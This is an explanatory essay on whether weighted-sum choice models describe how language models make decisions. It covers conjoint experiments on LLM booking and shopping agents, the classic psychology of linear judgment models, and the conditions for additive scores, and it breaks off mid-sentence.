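# Do weighted sums of factors describe how language models decide?

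## What it means to say that a model weighs factors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make choices that people used to make themselves, such as which hotel room to book, which product to pick in an online shop and which of two answers is better. To find out what drives these choices, researchers use the weighted sum, a tool borrowed from the study of human choice. Each feature of an option is multiplied by a weight, the results are added up, and the option with the higher total is usually chosen. Most of these researchers use a statistical version that goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden, who in the 1970s worked out how to infer preferences from choices among a fixed set of options.

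The everyday statement "The model cares more about price than about breakfast" could be a forecast of what the model will book, a claim about what would happen if a hotel changed its price, or a description of what goes on inside the model. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

### The vocabulary and the formula

A factor is a feature of an option that may influence the choice, such as the price of a room. Many papers use the word "attribute" instead. The value that a factor takes in a given option is its level: low, medium or high, say, or $180 a night. A weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies a difference on a factor before adding up the products, and the total is the score. (Engineers also speak of the "weights" of a neural network, meaning its billions of internal parameters. Those are something else entirely.)

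For a choice between two options, A and B, the standard formula is

P(A) = s(b0 + Σ w_f d_f)

P(A) is the probability that the language model chooses A. The term d_f is A's advantage over B on factor f, positive where A is better and negative where it is worse, so a cheaper room has a positive value on price. The factor's weight is w_f, and Σ means that the products w_f × d_f are added up over all factors. The constant b0 represents any preference for A that doesn't depend on its features. This is usually a position effect, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. The logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1, with a total of zero giving 50%.

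In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted this formula to choices between pairs of drugs, policies and software products. Each option had four factors, each of which was low, medium or high. They coded these levels as −1, 0 and 1, so an option's advantage on a factor could range from −2 to 2. They call the fitted formula a behavioural model, meaning a simple statistical model of a language model's choices.

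The total inside the brackets is on the log-odds scale. The odds of A are P(A) divided by 1 − P(A), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Adding 0.8 to the total always multiplies the odds by about 2.2, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. From a total of 0, the probability rises from 50% to 69%, while from a total of 3 it rises only from 95.3% to 97.8%. An analyst who looks only at choice rates can therefore miss large differences when those rates are near 100%. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found an example in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, where they added selling phrases such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of two otherwise equal products. In six of their test conditions, the models chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time, so the phrases looked equally strong. But the price increase needed to make the models choose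 that product only half the time ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

With some language models an analyst can read the log-odds directly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a raw number for every possible next token, and a fixed rule converts these numbers into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, showed that for a one-token answer such as "A" or "B" this rule is mathematically identical to McFadden's choice model. The log-odds of A against B equal the gap between the two raw numbers, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The identity covers only the last step, from raw numbers to answer. The network's design does not guarantee that the gap grows by the same amount with every extra point of guest rating, so this has to be tested empirically.

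### One hotel choice

Suppose a model has to book a room at one of two hotels. Hotel A has a guest rating of 9 out of 10, costs $220 and serves no breakfast. Hotel B has a rating of 8, costs $180 and includes breakfast. One rating point, $40 and the presence of breakfast each count as one step, and the weights are 1.2 for rating, 0.8 for price and 0.3 for breakfast, with no position effect.

| Factor | Weight | A's advantage in steps | Product |
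|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Price | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Breakfast | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | +0.1 |

The logistic function turns 0.1 into 0.525, so the model chooses A about 52.5% of the time. If A also served breakfast, the total would be 0.4 and the model would choose A about 59.9% of the time. The weights also imply that one rating point is worth 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 price steps, or $60 a night. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratios to work out what language models would "pay" for a harbour view or a refundable booking.

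In a choice this close, a modest position effect changes which hotel the model books more often. With a pull of 0.5 towards whichever hotel comes first, the model books A 64.6% of the time when A is listed first and 40.1% when B is. Real effects can be far larger. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models choices among New York hotels, and five of them chose the first-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. For models like these, the constant b0 far outweighs the other terms, and Kireyev did not try to estimate their preferences.

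The phrase "52.5% of the time" can mean different things at different temperatures. Above zero, the same prompt can produce different answers, and the figure can be the chance of A on that one prompt. Kireyev set the temperature to zero, as did Reusens and colleagues. At that setting a model takes its top-ranked token, so in principle it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. A fitted probability of 52.5% then describes the share of A answers over many prompts that have the same differences on the listed factors but vary in other ways.

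### Where the weights come from

The example gave the numbers 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3. In practice, an analyst gets such numbers by asking the model, by running an experiment that randomises the factors, or by fitting a regression to choices made without randomisation.

One way to get a model's weights is to name the factors in a prompt and ask how heavily it weighs each one. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) told two OpenAI models to make a decision, such as choosing between two condos, but to report only how heavily they were weighting each of five factors. The researchers repeated the question ten times in separate conversations and averaged the replies. Freedman and Toni had the model name the single factor that mattered most to its choice in one version, and give each factor a score between 0 and 1 in another. This method takes little work because it uses no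 choice data at this stage, but for the same reason a model can report a set of weights whether or not its choices follow them.

The experimental route is the conjoint experiment. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes its usual form. The researcher builds each option by drawing the levels of all its factors at random, shows two or more options side by side and records which one the respondent picks. Political scientists and others use the method to study people's preferences; here the respondent is a language model. From a large number of choices, the researcher estimates either a set of revealed weights or the factors' average effects on the probability that an option is chosen. Reusens and colleagues combined seven features of a Hong Kong hotel room, including view, floor and price, into 480 possible rooms and paired these at random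 to make 240 choices. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, started from real Amazon listings. They shuffled the positions of eight products on a mock shopping page and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and tags such as "Sponsored".

Regression on existing choices also yields revealed weights, but it needs a record of what the model chose and a measurement of every factor for every option. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 50,013 pairs of chatbot responses from 17 public sources and had 21 language models judge which response in each pair was better. The models also compared the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. A logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted each model's overall verdicts from its own comparisons. The qualities were not assigned at random, so a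 clearer response may well have been better in other ways too.

Many studies mix the two kinds of data. Kireyev drew a new price each time a hotel appeared and randomly included or omitted breakfast and free cancellation, but kept each hotel's real star rating, neighbourhood and chain. The prices came from each hotel's own listed range, so expensive hotels generally stayed expensive. The same regression therefore estimates the weight for breakfast from random assignment, while the weight for a chain depends on which hotels that chain happens to run in New York.

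### Prediction, cause and process

The predictive claim is that the weighted sum predicts the model's choices, including choices that weren't used to fit the weights. The causal claim is that if hotel A gained one rating point and nothing else about the two hotels changed, the log-odds of the model choosing A would rise by 1.2. The process claim is that the model reaches its choice by internally computing something like the products in the table and adding them up.

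A weighted sum can predict a model's choices well even when one of its weights misstates a factor's causal effect. Suppose that in the hotel example breakfast has no effect on the model's choices, but the model favours central neighbourhoods, and the central hotels on this booking site mostly serve breakfast. An analyst who records rating, price and breakfast but not neighbourhood will find a positive weight for breakfast, perhaps 0.3. This weight improves forecasts for new listings on the same site, because breakfast is still a good sign of a central location. But if hotel B stopped serving breakfast, the model would book it just as often.

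In Kireyev's data, GPT-5.4 appeared to strongly prefer Wyndham hotels, with a weight of 2.17 compared with an otherwise similar independent hotel. The weight fell to 1.23 once Kireyev added neighbourhood to the regression. Location had accounted for much of the apparent brand preference, and some other unrecorded feature may account for part of the rest. The surest remedy is for researchers to set the factors' values themselves. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that rewrites a shop's web pages before the shopping agent reads them. In one set of trials, they selected pairs of products with equal ratings and edited the pages to make the prices equal too, so neither factor could explain the choice.

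Even correct causal weights do not establish the process that produces the choices. If rating and price have three levels each and breakfast has two, there are 18 possible hotels and 324 ordered pairs. An experimenter could test every pair and find that each change of level shifts the log-odds by exactly the amount the weights imply. A machine that looked up each pair's probability in a stored table of 324 entries would pass the same test without multiplying or adding. Nobody supposes that a language model keeps such a table, but no number of choices among these hotels could distinguish the table from the weighted sum, because both give the same probabilities.

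Cao and colleagues write that their weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation", and that a judge may well weigh qualities differently from one query to the next. Freedman and Toni call their fitted model an "operational reconstruction". Plunkett and colleagues use stronger wording and speak of models describing their "internal processes", although they check those descriptions against weights from a logistic regression on choices.

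Correct causal weights also don't guarantee accurate predictions. Even if all three weights in the original hotel pair are exactly right, the best available prediction, that the model will book A, is wrong 47.5% of the time.

### Who uses weighted summaries

Most of the recent work audits shopping and booking agents. Allouah and colleagues found that a place in the top row of the page added 1.22 to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4, this multiplies the odds of choosing the product over an identical one in the bottom row by about 3.4. A platform that sells top-row placement, or a regulator who worries about it, needs the causal claim because they need to know what happens when someone moves a product, while a company that only wants to forecast its travel bill can use the predictive claim. That bill can vary considerably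 by model. On the same tasks in Kireyev's study, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

Another use is comparing moral preferences. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), it gathered 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million participants and summarised them as average marginal component effects, which are average changes in the probability of being spared when one factor, such as age, changes. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar exercise with language models, using 10,000 scenarios that vary nine factors. The exercise produced a list of nine effects for each model and measured how far that list lies from the human one. This compares verdicts,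 so two choosers with the same nine effects may have reasoned quite differently.

Freedman and Toni use the weights to check a language model's explanations. For each choice, they find the factor whose product, w_f d_f, most strongly supports the option that the behavioural model predicts, and compare it with the factor that the language model names as most important. In the hotel example, the predicted choice is A, and the rating is the only factor that favours it. If the language model books A, its explanation matches the weights if it cites the rating but not if it cites the price. A mismatch is evidence that the stated reason is a poor guide to the model's choices. Concluding that the model has misdescribed its own reasoning also requires the process claim.

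## Why a weighted sum can predict well without describing the process

Long before language models existed, psychologists had to distinguish predicting a judgment from describing how it was made. From the 1950s, they fitted weighted sums to the judgments of clinicians and other experts. The sums often predicted those judgments well, even when the experts described a far more intricate way of thinking. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces this method to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who wanted to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind".

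### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, took the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe such models. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests can distinguish. When aragonite slowly turns into calcite, the result is a paramorph, which has the same composition but a different structure. Hoffman thought that a regression fitted to a clinician's judgments resembles the chemical formula, because it is accurate at its own level and useful for prediction but doesn't describe the underlying structure.

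He illustrated the point with algebra. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's ratings from two scores with 95% accuracy. As long as the sum is positive, the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY gives the same number and so predicts the ratings equally well. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether the judge adds the scores or squares, multiplies and takes roots. Two quite different and plausible procedures can also give identical choices, as a later example will show. The point therefore holds even if one objects that these formulas are a single function written in two ways, and that nobody would seriously propose the longer one as a theory of thinking.

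Hoffman's data also show how easily a good fit can make a linear model look better than it is. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated the same people again several days later. For one judge, a weighted sum accounted for practically everything except the judge's own inconsistency. For the other, the sum correlated 0.829 with the ratings, and the judge's two sets of ratings correlated 0.836 with each other. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.) Both sets of ratings contain noise, but a formula contains none, so a perfect formula could have reached a correlation of 0.914, the square root of 0.836. By Hoffman's calculation, the sum missed 17.7% of the variance that was not noise, even though it predicted the judge's ratings about as well as the judge's other set of ratings did.

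In another case, a counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for an overall pattern. For example, he said two of the scores affected his rating only as a pair, and only when both were quite high or quite low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied paired scores together and discounted scores near the average. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's judgments, but a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman stressed that he had studied only one judge here, and concluded only that the more complex formula brought no demonstrable gain. D may still have described himself accurately, because Hoffman's formula was only one of many ways to turn his description into algebra.

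### Replacing the expert with a formula

Goldberg used a much larger set of judgments, which the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of either neurosis or psychosis. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores separated the two groups and that simply adding up the scores would work badly.

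Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings and then used the fitted sum to make the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the typical fitted sum correlated 0.31. Of the sums, 86% did better than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. Even when Goldberg fitted the sums to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they did better in 72% of the comparisons.

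An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work explains how a copy can be better than the original:

accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnoses and ratings that the sums don't predict, so it is positive if the psychologist picks up real patterns that no weighted sum can capture. For the typical psychologist, R_e was 0.46, R_s 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The first product is then 0.24 and the second about 0.05, and their total is close to the observed accuracy of 0.28. Replacing the psychologist with the weighted sum fitted to their ratings sets R_s to 1, which raises the first product to 0.31 and eliminates the second.

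So the formula gained about 0.07 by being perfectly consistent and lost about 0.05 by leaving out the psychologists' skill at reading patterns, which seems to have been slight but real. It predicted the diagnoses better than they did without fully describing how they judged. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed Meehl's data using models that account for how widely the scores within a patient's profile are scattered. These models fitted the psychologists' ratings better than the linear model did, and the departures from linearity formed systematic patterns that made psychological sense.

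Dawes at first believed that such formulas extract an expert's principles from inconsistent behaviour. Then he asked a research assistant to try random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor's effect. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported the results, and Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published them more fully in 1974. They put all the factors on a common scale and tried 10,000 sets of random weights on each data set. The table gives the average correlations with the true outcomes, as Dawes summarised them in 1979. The last column shows regressions fitted to the outcomes themselves and tested on cases not used in the fitting.

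| Task | Judges | Sums fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
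| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better than both. In three rows, equal weights also beat weights fitted to the outcomes by regression, because the samples were too small to estimate the best weights reliably. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

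He knew of one published case in which formulas fitted to experts' judgments did not predict better than the experts. Bank loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt with 74% accuracy, compared with 72% for the weighted sums fitted to their judgments. But when Goldberg rescaled the skewed financial ratios and refitted the sums, most of them were more accurate than the loan officers they were fitted to.

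The table shows how little the output of a weighted sum depends on its exact weights. It can't show how closely each formula matched the judges, because it measures accuracy about patients, students and ellipses. If two factors, X and Y, are uncorrelated and equally variable, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, even though the first gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the reverse. If the factors also follow a bell curve, the two sums rank the same option higher in about 80% of pairs. A sum that predicts a chooser's decisions well may therefore have its two most important factors in the wrong order. Dawes concluded in 1972 that linear models are valuable in practice but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

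### When a linear model fits

A weighted sum predicts well mainly when each factor moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the levels of the other factors. Dawes calls such a relationship conditionally monotone. A lower price should always make a hotel more attractive, though it may matter more for some hotels than for others. In the ellipse task, the experimenters computed the true value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. The formula consists entirely of interactions, so the effect of each factor depends on the other two. But raising i by one always adds j + k, which is positive, and the equally weighted sum correlated 0.97 with the true values.

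Suppose a chooser accepts a hotel only if it offers both breakfast and free cancellation. Half of all hotels offer breakfast, half offer free cancellation, and the two are independent. We count an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0, and fit the best weighted sum by least squares. Because the factors are independent, breakfast's weight is the difference in acceptance rates between hotels with and without it. The rate is one half with breakfast, since half of those hotels also offer free cancellation, and zero without breakfast. The weight is 0.5, and by symmetry so is the weight for free cancellation. The chooser accepts a quarter of all hotels, so the constant must be −0.25 for the weighted sum to have the same average.

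| Breakfast | Free cancellation | Actual answer | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

Every error has a size of 0.25, so the average squared error is 1/16. The variance of the answers is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The average squared error is one third of the variance, so the weighted sum explains two thirds of it. If the analyst predicts "accept" whenever the sum exceeds 0.5, every prediction is correct. But the sum wrongly implies that breakfast always adds 0.5, when breakfast changes the answer only if the hotel has free cancellation.

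How well the sum fits also depends on which hotels the chooser sees, even when the chooser's rule stays the same. If 90% of hotels offer each feature, the weights are 0.9 and the sum explains about 95% of the variance. If only 10% do, the weights are 0.1 and the sum explains about 18%.

A chooser who wants exactly one of the two features violates the condition altogether. Adding breakfast then makes the chooser more likely to pick a hotel without free cancellation and less likely to pick one with it. If each feature appears in half the hotels, these effects cancel, so both weights are zero and the sum explains none of the variation in the choices.

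Noise helps the linear model in two ways. Random error in the judgments shrinks all the standardised weights by the same proportion, which preserves their ratios, and it hides small departures from linearity. Error in the measured factors makes the best formula more nearly linear. Dawes and Mark Gold showed this for a rule that requires a minimum on each of two scores. If the scores are perfectly accurate, a candidate who falls just short on one should be rejected, however high the other is. If they are noisy, that candidate may really meet the minimum on the low score, and a very high score on the other makes it almost certain that they meet that minimum too. The best boundary between acceptance and rejection then allows trade-offs, and it approaches a straight line as the error grows. Something similar may happen in studies of AI judges such as the one by Cao and colleagues, where the factors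 are also judgments, about qualities like clarity.

Correlated factors make different weighted sums even harder to tell apart. If the correlation between X and Y goes from 0 to 0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y rises from 0.80 to 0.93, and on bell-curve data the two sums then pick different options in only 12% of pairs. Correlated factors also make the individual weights harder to interpret. In Hoffman's example, one factor correlates 0.4 with the judgments, a second does not correlate with them, and the two factors correlate 0.707 with each other. The regression would give the second factor a weight of −0.566 even if the judge had never seen that information. A conjoint experiment that draws each factor independently removes these correlations, so it tests a weighted sum harder than data from real listings does.

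### Three decision rules

Theories of how people choose between options with several factors often start from three simple rules:

- The weighted additive rule is the weighted sum taken literally, as a calculation that the chooser actually carries out.
- Tallying drops the weights. The chooser counts how many factors favour each option and takes the one with more.
- Take-the-best uses one factor at a time. The chooser starts with the most important, takes the better option if the two differ on it, and moves to the next factor only if they tie.

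Tallying and the weighted additive rule are compensatory, meaning that enough advantages on some factors can outweigh a disadvantage on another. The additive rule stops being compensatory when its weights are very unequal. Take-the-best is never compensatory.

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein describe take-the-best, a procedure they designed for inferences from memory, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. If she recognises both, she recalls the clue she trusts most, such as whether each city has a football team in the top league. If she knows of a team in only one city, she picks that city and stops. Otherwise she tries the next clue, and she guesses if she runs out. In their computer simulations, take-the-best matched or outperformed all its competitors, including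 multiple regression, in speed and accuracy.

On yes/no factors, a weighted sum with the right weights makes exactly the same choices as take-the-best, even though take-the-best ignores most of the information and never adds anything. Suppose the factors for choosing a hotel are, in order of importance, whether it is well rated, whether it is cheap and whether it includes breakfast, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If two hotels differ in rating, the better-rated one gets 4 points for it, and the other can get at most 3 from price and breakfast, so rating decides. If they tie on rating but differ in price, the cheaper one gets 2 points and the other can get at most 1 from breakfast, so price decides. If they differ only in breakfast, breakfast decides. The two methods therefore choose the same hotel in every possible pair, so no number of choices could show which method the chooser used.

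Many other weights would do the same, as long as the top weight exceeds the other two combined and the second exceeds the third. The weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3 in the earlier hotel example meet both conditions, because 1.2 is more than 0.8 plus 0.3, and 0.8 is more than 0.3. The equivalence can also hold with more than two levels. For four factors with three equally spaced levels, as in Freedman and Toni's study, the weights 27, 9, 3 and 1 reproduce take-the-best in every pair.

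Take-the-best and tallying choose the same hotel in most pairs. Three yes/no factors give eight different hotels and 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one hotel is at least as good on every factor and better on at least one, so all three rules choose it, whatever positive weights the additive rule has. In six more, tallying gives a tie. Take-the-best and tallying agree in two of the remaining three pairs. They contradict each other only when one hotel is well rated but expensive and without breakfast, and the other is poorly rated but cheap and with breakfast. A study with few pairs of this kind can report excellent predictions for any of the rules.

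Choices can still rule out some procedures. Suppose a chooser picks a well-rated hotel over a cheap one and over one that serves breakfast, when each has only that one advantage, but picks a hotel that is cheap and serves breakfast over the well-rated one. Take-the-best can't produce this pattern under any ordering of the factors. Factors measured on a fine scale, such as price in dollars, also help distinguish procedures. If price is the top factor, a one-dollar difference outweighs everything else under strict take-the-best, and no fixed set of weights can imitate that for ever smaller differences.

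Choice frequencies can help distinguish a weighted sum from take-the-best only with an assumption about errors. With the weights 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the logistic formula predicts that the chooser takes the well-rated hotel 90.9% of the time when price and breakfast also favour it, and 52.5% when both favour the other hotel. A chooser who follows take-the-best and makes errors at the same rate on all pairs would take the well-rated hotel equally often in both cases. But if errors are more common when the other factors favour the other hotel, take-the-best can produce the same frequencies as the weighted sum.

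In *Fast and effective*, 26 people chose between job candidates over 600 trials, taking about 1.5 seconds per choice. The experimenters specified the importance of each of three to five qualities. The study classified 59% of the participants as users of the weighted additive rule and 29% as users of take-the-best. Specifying the weights makes the comparison between the rules far more informative, because researchers can't adjust the weights afterwards until the additive rule predicts the same choices as take-the-best. Even so, a person whose choices best match the weighted additive rule need not have multiplied each quality by its weight in that time.

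### One process at two levels of detail

Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz (1979), in *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment*, argued that a regression and a process-tracing model can describe the same process at different levels of detail, and objected to treating them as rivals. Process tracing means following a decision while it happens, for example by asking people to think aloud or recording which information they look up.

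The argument works well for take-the-best on yes/no factors. Someone who knows the steps can work out that the weights 4, 2 and 1 will predict every choice, and those weights correctly show which factor wins when two conflict. But the same weights also fit a chooser who reads everything and adds it up, so we can't tell from them whether the chooser stopped reading after the rating. The argument fails for the chooser who demands both breakfast and free cancellation. For that chooser, the weighted sum gives a false answer about what adding breakfast to a particular hotel would do, so it isn't just a coarser description of the process.

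When two processes give the same choices, telling them apart takes evidence beyond the choices themselves. In *A framework for building cognitive process models*, Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020) require a process model to specify how the mind transforms information and to predict that process as well as behaviour. Take-the-best meets this standard because it implies that people stop looking up factors once they find one on which the options differ, while the weighted additive rule implies that they look up every factor. What people say about their own thinking is weaker evidence. When Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the factors by importance, Psychologist D gave the paired scores more points than his judgments supported.

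When a shopping agent has to open a page to see a product's reviews, we can check whether it opened that page. We have no such record when a language model receives all the factors in one prompt, so evidence about how the model decides has to come from its internal computation.

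## When factors add up and when they interact

A weighted sum assumes that the effect of one factor doesn't depend on the others. This fails for a chooser who accepts only hotels with both breakfast and free cancellation, because each matters only when the other is present. A weighted sum also assumes that equal changes in a factor always have equal effects, which can fail even when factors don't interact.

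### Additive and linear scores

An additive score has the form

V(x) = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + … + v_n(x_n)

Here x_1 to x_n are an option's levels on n factors. Each function v_i converts the level of factor i into points, regardless of the other levels. A linear score is the special case v_i(x_i) = w_i x_i. Suppose that raising a hotel's guest rating from 7 to 8 adds 1.5 points, but raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.5. If this holds at every price, with or without breakfast, the score is additive but not linear. The effect of price may also be curved.

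Freedman and Toni's linear model has one weight for each of its four factors, so the step from low to medium must count as much as the step from medium to high. An additive model of the same choices would have eight weights, one for each step of each factor. When a linear model predicts badly, an analyst should try an additive one before concluding that factors interact.

In an additive model, a factor's weight also depends on the range of levels being compared. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, let each v_i run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best and multiply it by a weight, so the weight is the value of going from the worst level to the best. If an analyst widens the price range from $180–$220 to $180–$400, price gets a larger share of the total weight, although the chooser's preferences are the same. For this reason, Bouyssou and Pirlot,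 in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of the mathematics of additive scores, call it a "common but critical mistake" to set weights by asking which factor is more important. Asking a language model how much price matters has the same problem unless the prompt makes the price range clear.

### Independence and double cancellation

An additive score can exist only if preferences satisfy independence, which means that when two options have the same levels on some factors, those levels never affect which option the chooser prefers. With three factors, the trade-off between any two can't depend on the third.

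Suppose a chooser prefers a hotel rated 9 at $220 to one rated 8 at $180 when both offer free cancellation, but prefers the cheaper hotel when neither does. An additive score can't produce this reversal, because free cancellation would add the same number of points to both hotels. Yet the chooser may still always prefer a higher rating and a lower price, other things being equal. Bouyssou and Pirlot call this property "weak independence": the order of preference within each single factor stays the same whatever the other factors are. It is close to what Dawes called conditionally monotone, and it doesn't guarantee additivity.

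In the ellipse task, an ellipse's true value is ij + jk + ik. When k is 1, an ellipse with i = 3 and j = 3 is worth more than one with i = 1 and j = 6 (15 against 13), but when k is 4, it is worth less (33 against 34). No additive score can reproduce both comparisons.

Some preferences violate even weak independence. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. They report that many specialists blame such violations on a poor choice of factors, and a better choice can remove an interaction. For example, the nightly price and the number of nights interact in their effect on a traveller's budget, but an analyst who records the total cost needs only one factor. So whether factors interact depends partly on how the analyst describes the options.

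With only two factors, independence adds nothing to weak independence, so additivity requires a further condition. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey used one called double cancellation in a 1964 paper. The table shows how a chooser might rank nine hotels, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Bouyssou and Pirlot give the same ranking with letters in place of hotels.

| Guest rating | $140 | $180 | $220 |
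|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Every row and every column is in the expected order, so the ranking satisfies independence. But the chooser prefers the hotel rated 8 at $140 to the one rated 9 at $180. Under an additive score, the price cut from $180 to $140 must therefore add more points than the rise in rating from 8 to 9. The chooser also prefers the hotel rated 7 at $180 to the one rated 8 at $220, so the cut from $220 to $180 must add more points than the rise from 7 to 8. Together, the two cuts must add more points than the two rises, so the hotel rated 7 at $140 should rank above the one rated 9 at $220. But the hotel rated 7 at $140 ranks sixth and the one rated 9 at $220 ranks fourth, so no assignment of points to ratings and prices, even a nonlinear one, can produce this ranking.

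Double cancellation rules out such patterns. Take any three levels a, b and c of one factor and any three levels d, e and f of another. If (c, e) is at least as good as (b, f), and (b, d) is at least as good as (a, e), then (c, d) must be at least as good as (a, f). The condition is called double cancellation because b and e both appear on each side and cancel when we add the two inequalities.

A three-by-three table is a weak test of double cancellation. If higher ratings and lower prices are always better, there are 42 ways to rank the nine hotels without ties. Only six of them violate double cancellation, and the other 36 all fit an additive score. A chooser who picked one of the 42 at random would therefore pass six times out of seven. Larger tables are a stricter test, because a table with five levels of each factor contains 100 three-by-three tables.

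### What follows when the conditions hold

The economist Gerard Debreu proved the central theorem in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. It applies when at least three factors matter to the chooser, their levels vary continuously, and the preferences form a consistent ranking without sudden jumps. If every group of factors is also independent of the rest, an additive score can reproduce the whole ranking. Smith and Dyer credit the result to Debreu and to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decision analysis. They add that the score is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Double cancellation is no longer a separate requirement, because independence is a much stronger condition with three factors than with two.

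The assumption about jumps rules out take-the-best when its top factor is price in dollars. That rule satisfies independence, but no additive score can represent it when the other factors also vary continuously.

Bouyssou and Pirlot show how an analyst could build the score from choices alone, using a difference on one factor to measure steps on another. Suppose the analyst fixes two prices, $180 and $220, and starts with a hotel rated 7 at $180. The analyst raises the rating of a $220 hotel until the chooser is indifferent between the two, say at 7.5. The analyst then compares a hotel rated 7.5 at $180 with another $220 hotel, and this time the chooser is indifferent when the $220 hotel is rated 8.5. Each step in rating offsets the same $40, so going from 7 to 7.5 is worth as much as going from 7.5 to 8.5. The analyst can find the curve this way without asking how important any factor is.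 For a language model, indifference can mean choosing each option half the time. Buecheler and colleagues looked for this point by raising the price of products with selling phrases.

Most experiments on language models use only a few levels per factor, and exact indifference is then rare. Independence and double cancellation are still necessary for the choices to fit a sum of scores, but they are no longer sufficient. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain that longer and longer cancellation conditions are also needed, and that no finite list of them covers every finite set of options. An analyst can still test any particular set of choices by writing each one as an inequality between sums and having a computer check whether any scores satisfy them all. If the choices are noisy, the analyst can look for the scores that violate the fewest inequalities.

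Even when suitable scores exist, the ranking of a small set of options may not determine them uniquely. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, a factor with three levels and a factor with two combine to give six options. The ranking of these options is consistent with placing the first factor's middle level either a third or two thirds of the way from its worst level to its best.

### Splitting a score into main effects and interactions

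When the conditions fail, we can still describe exactly how the factors combine. Let f be any function of two yes/no factors, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. Then

f(x, y) = c + a x + b y + g xy

The constant c is f(0, 0). The main effects a and b are the changes from adding one feature alone. The interaction is

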